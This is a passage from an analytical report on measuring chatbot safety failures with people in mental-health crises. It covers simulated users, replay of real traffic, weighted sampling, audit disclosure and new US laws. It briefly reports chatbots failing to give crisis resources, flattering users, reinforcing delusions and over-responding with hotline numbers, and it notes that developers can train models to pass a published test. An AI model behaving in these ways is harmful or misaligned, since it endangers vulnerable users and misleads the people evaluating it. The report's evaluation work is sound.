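*Beyond Simulations* also put Ash's conversational model through four existing tests. On 30 prompts from the Center for Countering Digital Hate about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, 6.2% of its replies were harmful, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. That 6.2% is about 400 times the 0.015% from real use, but the gap doesn't show that the test exaggerated the risk, because the two rates measure different failures. The test counted harmful material in reply to provocative prompts, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. The test also left out the classifier. All four tests used fixed prompts or scripts rather than simulated users, so the study cannot show whether simulated users would have given too high or too low a rate.

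The transcripts show how far real users can depart from a persona. One user had invented a code in which shapes stood for aspects of self-harm and colours for how close they were to acting. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier detected nothing, but the conversational model interpreted it correctly and gave crisis resources.

Checking whether a conversation included crisis resources is also a narrow measure of safety. In one of the three failures, the user left feedback saying that the urge to self-harm had gone away after they talked to Ash. A conversation can also include a hotline number and still be harmful in other ways.

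The audit also shows that one product's weights do not suit another. Suicidal thoughts or self-harm came up in 1% of the random sample of Ash conversations, while suicidal thinking or intent appears in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. One figure counts conversations and the other counts messages, but people plainly bring these problems to a mental health chatbot more often. Two chatbots with identical group failure rates could therefore have very different population failure rates.

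Denominators matter just as much for the rates from replay. GPT-5.4 had 3.7 self-harm failures per 100,000 turns. If the October 2025 share still applied, about 50 of every 100,000 messages would show signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If every failure came in reply to one of those 50, the chatbot would be failing in about 7% of its replies to such messages. That is a rough upper estimate, because some of the failures surely came in reply to other messages, but it shows that the failure rate can be very low across all messages and still be substantial for those that show suicidal thinking or intent.

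### Finding rare failures with a skewed sample

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare failures. OpenAI says its replays are practical only for behaviour that occurs at least about once in 200,000 messages, and that adversarial tests are still necessary for anything rarer.

Williams and colleagues suggest extending that limit by deliberately sampling conversations in which a failure is more likely, then correcting for the oversampling. In the invented example, suppose a particular severe failure happens only to users in acute crisis, in 1% of their conversations. These users account for 0.1% of use, so the population rate is 1 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would probably contain no such failures. If the developer instead takes all 10,000 from users in crisis, it can expect about 100 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Multiplying the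 observed 1% by the group's 0.1% share of use then gives the population rate. Random sampling would need 10 million conversations to find as many failures.

When the sample mixes several groups, each conversation needs its own weight:

R ≈ (1 ÷ n) × Σ (w × y)

Here n is the number of sampled conversations, y is 1 if the chatbot failed in a conversation and 0 if it did not, and w is the group's share of real use divided by its share of the sample. Suppose the developer grades 1,000 conversations from each of the three groups in the example and finds 1 failure in the ordinary group, 50 in the distressed group and 400 in the crisis group. The raw failure rate is again 15.03%. The weight is 2.97 for each ordinary conversation (99% divided by one third), 0.027 for each distressed one and 0.003 for each crisis one. The weighted rate is 0.184%, the true population rate.

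But more than half of that 0.184% comes from the single failure in an ordinary conversation. If the developer had found none, the estimate would have been 0.085%, and with two it would have been 0.283%. A simple random sample of 3,000 would have given a somewhat more precise estimate of R, but it would have included only about three people in crisis, far too few to show how the chatbot treats them. The best mix depends on whether the developer wants to know R, the failure rate for a small group, or the frequency of a failure that hardly occurs outside that group.

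The correction also requires that every conversation in which a failure could happen has some chance of being sampled. In practice, a classifier has to find the users in crisis, and it will miss some. If the developer grades only flagged conversations, the estimate treats the users the classifier missed as safe. The developer can guard against this by also sampling some unflagged conversations, as the Ash auditors did with their random 600, although a failure found there will carry a very large weight.

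Testers can weight simulated conversations in the same way, which would correct the 15.03% average without any new conversations. Weighting would not correct for simulated users who are too agreeable or too insistent. If the chatbot fails 40% of simulated people in crisis and 60% of real ones, multiplying the simulated rate by the right share still gives the wrong answer. To detect such a gap, the developer would also have to grade real conversations with people in crisis. About 370 would be enough to measure a rate near 40% to within five percentage points, but if 0.1% of conversations involve people in crisis, those 370 would be spread among about 370,000 conversations.

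## How developers, auditors and regulators should use the results

How realistic a test has to be depends on what people want to learn from it. Only the company that runs a chatbot could search 370,000 conversations for people in crisis, but many decisions do not require an exact failure rate. A developer that learns its chatbot can praise a manic user's plan to stop sleeping should fix the problem whether it happens once a day or once a year.

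| Use | Question it answers | What has to be realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Can the chatbot fail in this way? | The conversation in which it fails |
| Screening tool | Which models or behaviours need closer examination? | The ranking, so that more dangerous models tend to score worse |
| Representative sample | How often does the chatbot fail? | The users' behaviour, the mix of users and the product |

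### Stress tests

One believable conversation is enough for a stress test to succeed. Once a chatbot has answered Marta's hint with a morning routine, its developer knows that the chatbot can overlook such hints, even though few users write anything similar.

Someone should confirm the failure before acting on it. A clinician can read the transcript to check that the reply was unsafe and that a real person might have written the messages. The tester can then repeat the conversation several times in the product that people use. A failure that recurs in only one of 20 repeats still counts, because a chatbot's replies vary at random and a popular product will have many more than 20 such conversations. If the failure occurs only through the API, the fault is in the model, but the product's safeguards may be catching it.

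A pass supports a much narrower conclusion. If a chatbot has no serious failures in 200 conversations, the number recommended for VERA-MH, its failure rate with those simulated users is probably below 1.5% by the rule of three, assuming the conversations are independent. That limit does not apply to types of users the test left out, or to real people who behave differently from their simulated versions. Even a perfect score can mislead, as it did on OpenAI's hard prompts about extremism.

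Passes also become less informative as a developer reuses a test. OpenAI notes that conventional tests can saturate, meaning models pass them so easily that the scores no longer distinguish one model from another. A developer who trains a model on the conversations it failed may teach it to handle Marta's exact words but not the same hint from someone else. To check that a fix works more generally, the developer needs personas that were kept out of training, and new ones for later releases.

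### Screening tools

Suppose a company has 100 versions of a model, 20 of them dangerous, and cannot examine them all closely. It runs a simulated-user test that flags 80% of the dangerous versions and 30% of the safe ones.

| Test result | Dangerous | Not dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Passed | 4 | 56 | 60 |

The company finds 16 of the 20 dangerous versions by examining only the 40 flagged versions instead of all 100. But a flagged version has only a 40% chance of being dangerous, so anyone who assumed that every flagged version was dangerous would be wrong more often than right. A pass lowers the chance of danger from 20% to about 7%, which is still too high for a company to release a version based on a pass alone.

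Whether the company should also examine the versions that passed depends on the costs. Suppose an examination always reveals any danger. Examining a flagged version is worthwhile if releasing a dangerous version would cost more than 2.5 times as much as an examination (1 ÷ 0.4). For a version that passed, the threshold is 15 times (60 ÷ 4). Above that, the company should examine all 100 versions, and the screening test saves it nothing. Screening is therefore better suited to early development, when a team discards most versions anyway, than to the final decision about releasing a chatbot to millions of people.

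The company could instead make the test harder to pass. If the test then caught 19 of the 20 dangerous versions but also flagged 48 of the other 80, the company would have 67 versions to examine, and only one of the 33 that passed would be dangerous. The right balance also depends on how common dangerous versions are. If only two of the 100 were dangerous, the original test would flag about 31, of which one or two would be dangerous.

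In practice, nobody knows in advance that a test catches 80% of dangerous models. To find out, the company has to examine some of the versions that passed. If it chose 15 of the 60 at random, it would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the four dangerous ones. Running a second simulated-user test on the 60 would help only if that test missed different versions. If the simulated users in both tests accept help too readily, both tests will tend to miss chatbots that withdraw good advice when the user resists.

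A screening test can be useful even if every failure rate it reports is wrong, as long as dangerous models score worse than safe ones. The evidence is fairly encouraging for comparisons between models. Petri and the WildChat replay ranked models almost identically, and the simulated twins in PRISM-X ranked four chatbots much as people did. The evidence is worse for comparisons between situations, because the simulated patients in the medical advice trial did not struggle with the same scenarios as people did. Developers might therefore use simulated users to identify which model needs attention, but not to predict which medical problems its users will find hardest to describe.

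### Representative samples

A tester estimating how often a chatbot fails has to check the result against real use, because errors can be hard to see in an average.

In the customer-service experiment by Seshadri and colleagues, the overall success rates with simulated customers and American participants were less than five percentage points apart. But within each level of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 points on average. The differences on hard and moderate tasks partly cancelled out in the overall rates, but they would not for a company whose customers brought mostly moderate tasks.

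In a representative sample, a single failure matters mainly as part of a count. Three failures in 100,000 conversations, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 8.8 failures per 100,000. That interval accounts only for chance. If the simulated users are more agreeable than real users, a larger sample will narrow the interval without correcting the bias.

A convincing check must be able to show that the estimate is wrong, as it could when Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before looking at the real rates. SIM-VAIL, VERA-MH and *Lost in Delusion* include no comparable check against real conversations with vulnerable users, so developers, auditors and regulators should not multiply their overall percentages by a chatbot's number of users to estimate how many people receive unsafe replies.

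### Simulated participants in security and privacy research

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* considers which of these uses simulated people are good enough for. Its researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Notre Dame, derived 30 tests from 15 published studies of how people handle online security and privacy. For each test, they created simulated participants similar in age, sex, education and income to the original ones, gave them the same questions or choices, and compared the overall results with those from people. The twelve language models they tested had average scores between 50 and 64 out of 100.

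Those scores are less impressive than they seem. Eleven of the tests measure whether a change in circumstances makes people behave differently, such as whether they reveal more on a casual website than on a formal one. On these tests, a simulation scores 50 if the change makes no difference, and less than 50 if it has the opposite effect to the one found in people. The median score was 51.5, which corresponds to a change of about 15% in how often the simulated participants did something, for example from 50% to 57.5%. The formula also gives larger effects higher scores without comparing their size with the effect in people, so a high score does not show that a simulation got the size right.

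The results depended heavily on how the researchers described the simulated participants. One test examined whether people are more willing to give a website truthful information when it links to a privacy policy. When the researchers described participants' general attitudes to privacy, almost all of them gave false information, with or without the link. When the researchers tailored the description to the situation, all 100 gave false information without the link and only 21 did with it, which the researchers considered close to the published result.

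But tailored descriptions made the participants too alike when they answered questions about their attitudes. When asked whether they shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away, 754 of 759 participants with tailored descriptions gave the highest possible answer, compared with 461 of 759 with the general description. Simulated users in safety tests may also be too alike, since testers write their personas around a particular vulnerability.

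Larger and newer models were not reliably better at imitating people. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average score, 10 points below its smaller version, GPT-4.1 Mini. The researchers suspect that more capable models are too consistent and rational to imitate the shortcuts people take. So testers cannot assume that replacing the simulator with a newer model will make their results more realistic.

The researchers judge simulated participants good enough to suggest possible problems but not to estimate quantities. They are also wary of using simulated participants for adversarial testing, because the participants often applied security rules too strictly.

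The paper's caution about adversarial testing applies mostly to products that pass. A simulated user who never takes risks online won't run into a flaw that affects people who do, so the product may pass when it should fail. A flaw that a simulated user finds exists, however unusual that user is, but researchers still have to judge whether a real person could run into it. The paper recommends that experts assess how plausible that is and decide which risks matter most.

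Most of the original studies took place in the United States, and participants each made a single choice or filled in a questionnaire. The results therefore provide little direct evidence about long conversations with someone in distress.

### How developers report and use their tests

System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, mix information about how a model behaves in rare, difficult situations with information about how often it is likely to misbehave after release. OpenAI acknowledges that developers across the industry have used conventional safety tests to assess both at once. It now considers replay better for predicting how often a model will misbehave, and still uses hard tests and red teaming to study rare, difficult situations.

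The GPT-6 Astra system card includes the right warning about its error rates, but readers can easily come across a percentage without the warning. In simulated self-harm conversations, 93.7% of GPT-5.5's messages were safe. This does not show that about 6% of its replies to real people who mention self-harm are unsafe, but a reader who sees only the percentage might conclude that. To prevent this mistake, a system card could state next to each percentage how the testers made the conversations difficult and whether the figure counts messages or conversations.

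Comparing a new model with the previous one on the same test avoids some of the problem, but small differences mean little, so an improvement from 94% to 95% is not a good reason to go ahead with a release. OpenAI uses its hard prompts in system cards and launch decisions, although results on them often wrongly predicted whether a kind of failure would become more or less common in real use. A severe new failure on a hard test is still a good reason to delay a release.

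Developers can also check how accurate their tests with simulated users are. OpenAI measures the error its replay system introduces by simulating a model already in use and comparing the results with that model's real behaviour. Similarly, before testing a new model, a developer could run its simulated users against the current one and compare the failures with those in real conversations with similar people. If the current chatbot fails 20% of simulated users in crisis and 35% of real ones, the test understates the failure rate, at least for that chatbot. The gap may be different for the new model, so adding 15 points to its result would not be a safe correction.

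A method with occasional large errors is hard to use for urgent decisions. OpenAI points out that when its system predicts a large increase in some misbehaviour, the team may not know whether the increase is real or an artefact of the simulation. The sensible response is to read the failing conversations and repeat the test, so developers need to set aside time for this before launch.

### What an audit should disclose

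An outside auditor usually cannot compare its results with real traffic, so it should tell readers enough to judge what the results apply to. Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot has a "15% failure rate for suicidal teenagers". The report would be more useful if it explained that a language model played six suicidal teenagers ten times each, that the testers used new accounts in the mobile app during the first week of November, and that the chatbot failed to mention any outside help in nine of the 60 conversations.

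The longer version lets a reader work out that chance alone would allow a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 27% for these simulated teenagers. The uncertainty is probably larger, because ten conversations with one persona are not as informative as conversations with ten different personas. An audit should disclose at least the following:

- How the testers chose the personas, which real group each one is meant to represent, and whether they left any out of the results.
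- The instructions to the simulated user, especially any instruction to provoke a failure, keep a false belief or persist after a refusal.
- The number of attempts with each persona, the rule for ending a conversation, and whether the published result includes every attempt or only the worst.
- The model that played the user, since a different one can change the results considerably.
- The version of the product, the date, the type of account, and whether features such as memory and parental alerts were active. OpenAI and Common Sense Media could have settled much of their dispute with a list of when each account was linked.
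- The denominator, meaning whether the rate is a share of messages, conversations, personas or something else, and which cases the auditor excluded.

Readers also need to know how the judge defined a failure and how often people agreed with its decisions. Publishing the transcripts would let others check individual failures, though auditors may have to remove details that could help someone harm themselves.

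If an auditor publishes every persona and prompt, a developer can train its chatbot to pass that particular test. The auditor can instead publish a few complete examples, share the rest with a regulator or another research group, and keep some personas secret for the next audit. It can still explain publicly how it calculated the failure rate.

### What regulators ask for

US officials have begun to demand safety tests for chatbots, but they mostly let companies choose the tests. The rules also call for several kinds of evidence, and a test that provides one kind may be of little use for another.

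#### California's 2025 companion-chatbot law

California's first law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), requires evidence from real use but does not require a test before release. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it in October 2025. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Operators must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many such referrals they issued.

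The number of referrals comes from real conversations, but the law limits the report to the items it lists, and the number of users at risk is not one of them. The state therefore won't be able to calculate a failure rate from these reports alone. If an operator reports 50,000 referrals one year and 100,000 the next, it may have gained users, become better at detecting danger or started showing the notice to people who don't need it.

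Operators must also use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thinking, and several other states have similar requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots* notes that none of these laws sets a specific threshold for ending a conversation, and that companies still have to decide when a user is expressing suicidal thoughts. A simulated-user test can help compare detection methods, but it cannot establish where the threshold should be, because the tester decides which messages count as signs of danger.

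#### Adam's Law

California's newer law, SB 1119, goes much further for children. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. It is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

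Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion chatbot that children may use, an operator must carry out a risk assessment. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the assessment must describe the methods and summarise the results of any evaluation of the harms that the law covers. An operator that relies only on public benchmarks must justify this. The law does not specify whether evaluations should use simulated users, human testers or replay, and it sets no maximum failure rate.

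The law requires operators to test whether "representative samples" of real children and parents can find and use the safety features. It does not require representative samples for tests of what the chatbot says to a child.

Simulated-user tests are well suited to checking whether a chatbot still does some of the things operators must take reasonable measures to prevent, such as flattering users excessively or discouraging a child from talking to an adult about a safety concern. If it does, that alone does not show that the operator's measures were unreasonable, because reasonable measures may sometimes fail.

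The law's wording also affects what counts as a failure. In cases of credible and imminent danger, operators can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher reports that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, but an audit that found only a missing parental alert would not establish a breach of this rule.

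Operators will also need independent audits. The first is due by January 2029 for existing chatbots, but companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor mainly checks whether the operator has policies and controls that comply with the law, and describes how the operator tested its safeguards. The public will see only a high-level summary, and reports submitted to the state's attorney general are confidential. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to check the personas or denominators behind an operator's results.

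Another law, AB 1405, may determine how much auditors disclose. It creates a state registry and standards for AI auditors, and Newsom signed it in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Adam's Law has two versions of its audit rules, and only one requires the audit report itself to describe the auditor's methodology. If AB 1405 takes effect by 1 January 2027, the version without that requirement applies. The AB 1405 standards will then have to require auditors to disclose their methodology if people are to know what an audit's results mean.

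MLex (2026) reports that in July, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic, Illinois became the first US state to require third-party audits of large developers of the most advanced AI models.

#### The attorneys general

In December 2025, a group of US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to 13 AI companies demanding better protection against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They wanted the companies to run "reasonable and appropriate safety tests" before releasing a model, publish the results, record incidents publicly and allow independent researchers to test models before release. They asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* lists the states and territories involved.

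The letter does not name a test or a pass mark. It defines a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, including one in which the chatbot appears human. A wrong date in a history answer would meet that definition, but most simulated-user tests check for replies that reinforce a user's delusion. Two companies could therefore both report a "delusional output rate" after measuring almost entirely different things.

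The letter's evidence includes reports of deaths, psychosis and violence involving real people, but many of its examples of conversations with children come from a report by the campaign group ParentsTogether Action on Character AI accounts registered to children. The attorneys general conclude that such conversations are more widespread than they had imagined. Conversations on test accounts can show that a chatbot will say these things to an account registered to a child, but not how many children hear them. One headline cited in the letter says that AI companions groom children "every 5 minutes", which is a rate per unit of time spent talking to the chatbots.

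#### Europe and medical devices

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, puts more emphasis on whether results hold outside a test. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, commit to evaluations with external validity, meaning the results are a reasonable guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. But the code is voluntary, and that chapter concerns large-scale risks, such as harmful manipulation, more than a chatbot's replies to one person in crisis.

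Chatbots that companies offer as treatment face a different standard. In November 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked its digital health advisers what evidence it should require for mental-health products that use generative AI. Adam's Law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the FDA regulates it as a medical device. A company that claims its product treats depression needs evidence that real patients improve, which tests with simulated patients cannot provide.

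#### Lawsuits

Someone who sues over harm must link the chatbot's behaviour to what happened to a real person. Under Adam's Law, a child can sue an operator for certain violations only if they caused the child actual harm, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The most relevant evidence is the child's own conversation. An operator must keep the relevant records for at least three years if it has warned a parent of an imminent danger, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

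A persona audit could still matter in such a case, because the law covers psychological harm only if it is severe and reasonably foreseeable. If a published audit had shown the same failure six months earlier, the company would find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The audit's failure rate would matter much less than the date the company learned of the failure.

### Precaution and penalties

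Supporters of early regulation can point out that waiting for better evidence puts people at risk. If regulators waited for someone to measure the true failure rate, a company could delay regulation by not measuring it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119* analysis cites studies of chatbots' addictive nature and several cases in which users harmed or killed themselves as reasons to act while research continues.

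This is a strong argument for measures whose drawbacks are small compared with the possible harm, such as fixing a confirmed failure, showing a crisis line or delaying a release for further tests. Other precautions carry risks of their own. An alert to an abusive parent could endanger a child, and Adam's Law makes an exception for notifications that risk serious harm. A chatbot that answers every mention of sadness with a hotline number might also discourage people from saying more.

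A coalition of business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objects to the audits themselves in *CalChamber Led Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026). The coalition argues that auditors need clear standards, and that such standards do not suit a question as complex as how a platform affects minors. It adds that even academics who have spent their careers studying technology have not reached clear conclusions about its effects, and that audits under European law have been expensive.

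The objection is persuasive about harm, because an auditor cannot determine from a transcript whether a chatbot made a child more depressed. It is much weaker about behaviour. An auditor can check whether a chatbot claimed to be human, or whether it offered a crisis line after a child mentioned suicide, and can ask clinicians to review doubtful cases. Auditors can also check whether an operator has the safeguards it claims to have.

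The case against basing penalties on an unvalidated failure rate is stronger. Adam's Law allows civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones. Suppose 100,000 children discuss self-harm with a chatbot, and it fails in 40% of simulated conversations about it. Applying that rate to the children would give 40,000 affected and a maximum negligence penalty of $200 million. If the chatbot really fails 10% of them, the maximum should be $50 million. The law does not require courts to calculate penalties this way, and the number of affected children should come from records of real conversations.

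Penalties based on test scores would also give companies a reason to choose easy tests. Because a risk assessment must include the results of any evaluation of the covered harms, a company that invents a harder test will have more failures to report. If regulators fined companies for high failure rates, the company that looked hardest for problems could pay the most. Regulators can avoid this by penalising companies for ignoring a confirmed failure or misreporting their results, and by requiring all companies to run some of the same tests.

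A company that disputes an auditor's failure rate is usually the only one that can produce a better figure. Regulators could reasonably ask it to measure the rate in a random sample of relevant conversations, state the denominator, and have independent experts check the grades. Until the company does this, regulators can require it to investigate and fix the failures the auditor found, without assuming that the same percentage of real users experienced them.
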